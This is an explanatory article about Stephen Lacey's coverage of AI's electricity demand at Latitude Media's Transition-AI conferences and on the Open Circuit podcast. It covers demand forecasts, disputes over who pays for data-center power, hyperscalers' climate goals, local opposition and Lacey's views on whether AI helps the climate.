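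Latitude did well to quote Koomey's doubts so early, but it also made at least one large mistake. In its review of 2024, it wrote that American electricity demand could "more than quadruple" in five years, to 128 gigawatts, and credited the forecast to the consultancy Grid Strategies. S&P's total for 2023 was already more than three times that, so the 128 gigawatts must be the expected increase. The error matters because readers had to judge from such numbers whether the alarm was justified.

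### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

When Transition-AI returned to Boston on June 12, 2025, its subject was "energy infrastructure in the era of AI-driven load growth". Latitude had aimed the New York conference at heads of innovation and people who buy IT for utilities. Latitude Media's *Transition-AI 2025* (2025) instead invited project finance bankers, power developers and data center operators, and told them that the availability of energy was the biggest limit on AI's growth, ahead of chips, servers or land.

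Lacey asked Vijay Gadepally of MIT Lincoln Laboratory whether more efficient models and chips could offset the forecast rise in demand. Other speakers discussed nuclear power, batteries and how to finance data centers, and Lacey recorded an episode of Open Circuit on stage. AI as a tool for the grid was now discussed mainly in a session on start-up investing, where one of the investors came from Prelude Ventures, a backer of Latitude. The change of subject had brought in a new group of companies with a commercial interest in it. An executive of FlexGen, the conference's top sponsor, helped present the case for batteries in data centers.

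Latitude Media's *Rewriting the clean energy playbook for the AI era* (2026) described how AI had become the "center of gravity" for the energy industry during 2025. Technology companies had committed more than $1 trillion to computing infrastructure, and utilities planned to spend another $1 trillion on the grid. Developers wanted electricity as soon as possible ("speed to power") and were trying batteries, fuel cells, geothermal, nuclear and gas plants on their own sites. The program for the San Francisco conference on April 13 and 14, 2026 treated gas as one of several options in use, whereas the May 2024 event had presented new gas plants as a problem to solve.

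But the organizers also scheduled a session on the risks of tying the future of clean energy to AI, and another on how to keep ordinary customers from paying the extra cost of serving hyperscalers.

AI's electricity demand has also given Lacey a new reason to cover some of his older subjects. In an episode of Latitude Media's Open Circuit, he announced the company's Flex Summit for October 2026 and said that distributed capacity and flexibility at the edge of the grid were "having a moment because of all the new demand on the system".

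## What has Open Circuit said about powering AI, and which views are Lacey's own?

Lacey launched Open Circuit with Shah and Hamilton, his co-hosts on The Energy Gang until 2021. In the announcement for Latitude Media, he wrote that former listeners had spent four years asking whether the three would reunite. He thought people in the industry still needed a clear weekly discussion of the most important news, even though podcast listeners had far more choice by then. The first episode came out on February 14, 2025, less than a month into Donald Trump's second term.

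Lacey usually opens a topic with the news, sometimes plays a clip of a politician or executive, and then questions his co-hosts in turn. Most of the opinions about AI therefore come from other people on the show. Lacey's questions may reflect his own views or ones he only wants to test, but he has said plainly what he thinks a few times.

Hamilton, a policy specialist who had once worked for a utility, left around the end of 2025, with a final episode about her 40-year career. Caroline Golin was the new co-host in the next episode that Latitude Media lists. She had first appeared as a guest in June 2025, after leaving Google that spring. She had worked on energy there for nearly eight years, rising to global head of market development and innovation. She brought useful knowledge of how a hyperscaler buys power, along with some loyalty to the way Google did things. Latitude Media's credits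 for the regular episodes from mid-July to mid-August 2026 name Lacey, Shah and a special guest, but not Golin.

### How much demand, and at what price?

The hosts recorded their first long discussion of data centers on February 5, 2025, and released it on February 21. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had recently pledged $500 billion for Stargate, a network of AI data centers. Days after that pledge, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that, in Lacey's summary, matched American ones with a tenth of the computing power and energy. Utility stocks had fallen as investors wondered whether AI would need as many power plants as they had expected.

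Lacey gave his own answer in Latitude Media's transcript, where he told Shah that Shah's first reaction was right: even if DeepSeek's claims were true, an enormous wave of demand was coming. Later he explained that cheaper models would spread more widely and still need many data centers. But he also said nobody knew how the AI companies would make money, and he asked what would happen to the energy contracts if the buildings stood half empty. The demand did come, and in November 2026 Latitude Media reported on a study that found hyperscale data centers using nearly as much power as Michigan. In late 2025 the show returned to his worry about a bubble with an episode on what circular deals between AI companies might mean for grid investments that take 20 years to pay off.

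Shah put the credible new demand at 25,000 megawatts by 2030. He also said that data centers' yearly consumption had doubled to about 170 terawatt-hours under President Biden and would double again to 350. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, since 25,000 megawatts running at about 82% of full power all year would use the extra 180 terawatt-hours. He did not find the total frightening, but he worried about a single site that might draw 1,000 megawatts around the clock from a grid that wasn't designed for it.

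His main point was that electricity for a site of that size would cost about $100 per megawatt-hour, whatever source the developer chose. Solar power is cheap at noon, but a data center also runs at night, so the developer has to add about eight hours of batteries and a backup gas plant. Shah gave the same price for new gas, geothermal and nuclear power. One round number for such different technologies can't be a careful estimate, and he seems to have meant it partly as a bargaining position. Some consultants still valued energy savings at $30 per megawatt-hour. A cooling system that saves 10,000 megawatt-hours a year is worth $300,000 annually at that price and $1 million at Shah's.

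Hamilton was less alarmed. She had told Lacey on The Carbon Copy in 2024 that the issue was overhyped, and she still thought developers could avoid much of the trouble by building in 200-megawatt blocks near spare wind power. Lacey agreed on the size, because few places on the American grid could supply a site of one to five gigawatts. Shah replied that even spare wind needs eight to 12 hours of storage before a data center can depend on it.

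The second half of the episode was Lacey's interview with Peter Freed, formerly of Meta, from the Washington conference in December, before the DeepSeek news. Freed accepted a McKinsey forecast of 50 gigawatts of new demand by the end of the decade, but he was just as sure that utilities' own projections were wrong. He said demand had been flat for so long that some utilities kept their list of connection requests in a spreadsheet, and developers were now filing duplicate requests in several places. He said "two people and their dog in a pickup truck" were becoming data center developers, and that he had never seen so much speculation in his 15 years around the business.

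Freed also explained why timing mattered. A data center takes three or four years to build, so the projects that broke ground in 2025 would start drawing serious power in 2027 and 2028. New nuclear plants would not be ready until 2032, even if everything went well. Like Janous, he wanted utilities to get more out of the existing grid in the meantime, including gas plants that sit idle for much of the year. Freed now advises both utilities and technology companies.

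### The dispute over who pays

Regulators usually let a utility recover its costs by dividing them among groups of customers. If a data center's contract does not cover the cost of serving it, the utility may recover the rest from other customers. This cost shift is hard to detect when the contract is secret.

Ari Peskoe, a legal expert at Harvard, came on the show in April 2025 to discuss this. According to Latitude Media's *Who's really paying AI's power bill?* (2025), he had found a pattern across 40 state regulatory proceedings of regulators approving special contracts between utilities and data centers with minimal public scrutiny. The contracts could move billions of dollars in infrastructure costs onto ordinary customers. Peskoe and Eliza Martin made the same case on Volts, another energy podcast. Both shows presented the cost shift only as a possibility, and the secrecy that allows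 it also prevents outsiders from measuring it.

Two months later, at the live recording in Boston, Hamilton said rates were going up everywhere. Golin, then still a guest, disputed that AI was to blame. In Latitude Media's transcript, she argues that a regulated utility can charge data centers in a way that protects other customers, and that if it fails to, "we're not working hard enough with our regulators". She said Google had never wanted others to pay for its infrastructure and that she didn't think its competitors did either.

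Shah believed her about the intention but told the audience that anyone in the data center business knew the rest was "bull". He described a technology company comparing five proposals and choosing power at $64 per megawatt-hour over power at $79. The developer asking $79 had worked hard with the utility to avoid a cost shift, while the one asking $64 had talked somebody local into a cheaper deal. The finance chief takes the lower price without meaning to harm anyone, he said, and poorer households in Baltimore pay more.

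A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. It would pay about $69.2 million a year at the higher price and $56.1 million at the lower one, a difference of about $13.1 million. If the utility had to recover that difference from a million other customers, each would pay about $13 more a year. For a 1,000-megawatt campus, each would pay $131 more.

However, Shah named no contract, and he seems to have meant the two prices as an illustration. Such a gap could also come partly from a real difference in cost, for instance if one site is next to a power line with spare capacity.

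His other example, from his home state of Maryland, gives some support to Golin. In Shah's account, Microsoft asked state regulators to charge it for a new transmission line that served its data centers. The regulators followed their usual practice and spread the cost over all customers, because that took three days and a special case would have taken six months. Golin wanted legislatures to settle the matter. She praised a new Minnesota law that requires utilities to offer rates letting data centers invest in their own power supply without passing the cost on to other customers. Many utilities had told her they would gladly make such deals but needed a legislature or governor to tell them to.

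Golin and Shah agreed that good rules could prevent a cost shift, but disagreed about whether companies would choose to pay more where the rules were weak. Peskoe's findings favor Shah's view, because confidential contracts give companies a chance to pay less. Golin's remedy has still spread, as Latitude's 2026 count of special data center rates showed.

Neither of them discussed how a large new customer can lower other people's bills. Much of what a utility spends on wires and poles is fixed, so higher sales spread that expense over more electricity. According to Latitude Media's summary of a later episode that covered this, big new loads have moderated prices in some states, while storms and work to strengthen the grid have raised them elsewhere. Whether a data center raises or lowers its neighbors' bills depends a good deal on how much the utility has to build for it.

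Lacey did not take a side in Boston. He had brought up two of the stricter arrangements in February, but he did so to ask Shah which ideas deserved attention. One was the minimum payments in Meta's agreement with the utility Entergy in Louisiana. The other was a proposal in Ohio that data centers pay for at least 85% of their predicted demand even if they use less.

### Clean power goals and local opposition

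Lacey was more willing to give an opinion on whether technology companies would keep their climate promises. In the February episode he said he thought they genuinely cared about buying clean energy, but he pointed to Meta's large gas contract in Louisiana and the gas turbines ordered for the first Stargate project. The companies had recently dropped diversity programs and content moderation, and he wondered whether they now felt free to burn more gas "without facing the same sort of social consequences".

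His co-hosts were more confident. In Boston, Hamilton said most of the companies were doing all right, although she said their emissions had risen 150% between 2020 and 2023, with indirect emissions making up most of the increase. Shah said the companies were privately telling even Trump's cabinet members that they would not abandon their goals.

Golin explained why the goals had become harder to meet. For years, companies had signed long contracts for the output of single wind or solar farms and counted the megawatt-hours. This worked while the grid had spare capacity to supply the data centers when the wind dropped. Around 2023, her team at Google saw in utilities' plans that the spare capacity was disappearing faster than new technology could replace it. This excited her because she doubted that so many companies would have pursued nuclear power without a shortage.

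On August 7, 2026, the show discussed "the end of the corporate net-zero era". In its notes for the episode, Latitude Media says many of the biggest companies are walking away from their targets and technology companies are scrambling to explain their rising emissions. Lacey's doubt in February 2025 has held up better than Shah's assurance. In keeping with Lacey's preference for covering solutions, Latitude Media also asks whether abandoning the targets could be good for the climate, if companies find more effective ways to help than a distant target.

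With Golin as a host, the show spent much of spring 2026 on how hyperscalers make decisions. One episode examined why they sign gas deals and how Latitude Media expected those deals might affect rates. Another, Latitude Media's *A reckoning for the ‘electro-bros’* (2026), criticized their planning, saying that every hyperscaler has a hugely ambitious project but very few plan more than three years ahead. Such short planning fits poorly with Freed's timetable, in which a nuclear plant ordered in 2025 would open after 2032. The hosts also returned to Hamilton's argument about size, and Latitude Media asked whether smaller data centers spread around the grid would overshadow gigawatt campuses.

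In July they discussed companies that hope to avoid the grid altogether. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had forecast more than 40 gigawatts of generation on data centers' own sites by 2028, mostly from gas turbines, engines and fuel cells. The guest, Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus, called that timeline a fantasy and expected batteries and flexible demand to matter more. He may be right, but Voltus was hardly neutral, and it bought a battery storage platform in November.

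By then public opposition had become as serious an obstacle as the grid. The August 7 episode opened with Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott had announced a pause on data centers to audit their effect on water and electricity. New York had imposed a moratorium a few weeks earlier. Abbott had recently called Texas the center of the AI boom, but according to the episode notes, he changed course because of a difficult re-election campaign and a sharp shift in public opinion. The main question was whether states would use the pauses to improve their grids and build clean energy.

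A former Microsoft executive had told the show that spring that companies would win back communities through engineering rather than communications. Latitude Media introduced him as the inventor of PUE, a standard efficiency measure that divides a data center's total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computers. On September 30, in *Utilities and Big Tech lost trust. How can they earn it back?*, Lacey (2026) offered a similar remedy: better use of the existing grid and batteries spread among customers. Efficient buildings and batteries could ease the strain on the grid, but they would do less to win over people who object to AI itself.

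Shah had warned in Boston of an "extraordinary political catastrophe" because one in six American households could not pay its monthly energy bills. On November 10, 2026, a week after the midterm elections, Lacey released an episode called "Did energy prices break MAGA?"

### Lacey on whether AI will help the climate

Lacey's strongest statement about AI came at the end of the Boston recording. He had played a clip in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI might improve solar power or solve nuclear fusion, and asked Shah whether AI would be a net benefit to the environment. Shah said it would be "horrible". He expected AI to raise productivity enormously, but thought people would waste electricity on silly pictures and miners in poorer countries would have to dig up far more material so that the richest billion could prosper.

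"I think that's a bunch of horse crap," Lacey answered. He granted that a lot of "stupid stuff" would come out of AI but said Shah was ignoring its scientific potential, such as discovering new materials and drugs. Shah reminded Lacey of his 2018 hopes for the internet of things and offered to bet on the result.

Lacey's reply did not fully answer the objection. He had asked Shah about the environment, and new drugs, though a great benefit, are not an environmental one. Better materials could cut emissions if they led to cheaper batteries or solar cells, but only once someone manufactured them at scale. Late that year, in its episode on the AI bubble, Latitude Media was still asking whether energy would ever have an "AlphaFold moment", a breakthrough like the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

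He sounded more cautious on October 14, 2026, when his guest was Priya Donti, the MIT professor who had joined his first live show about AI in 2023. In *AI and climate*, Lacey (2026) wrote that people had recently asked whether AI would save the climate and now asked whether it would wreck it. "The truth is somewhere in between," he added. He recalled the early promises, first among them breakthroughs in materials, and said many people felt they had got "hulking gas plants" and higher electricity prices instead.

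This is his clearest position on AI and climate, but "somewhere in between" is vague enough to include a large net benefit or a large net harm, and he attributes the complaint about gas plants to other people. Still, in 2025 he had used materials discovery to argue against Shah, and now he listed it among the promises that had disappointed people.

Lacey has said very little about AI's risks outside energy and the economy. Around September 2026, Open Circuit ran an episode on the collapse of public trust in AI, but Latitude Media's one-line summary describes that distrust spreading to the infrastructure that powers AI. He does not appear to have taken a public position on whether people could use AI to do serious harm or whether its developers could lose control of it.
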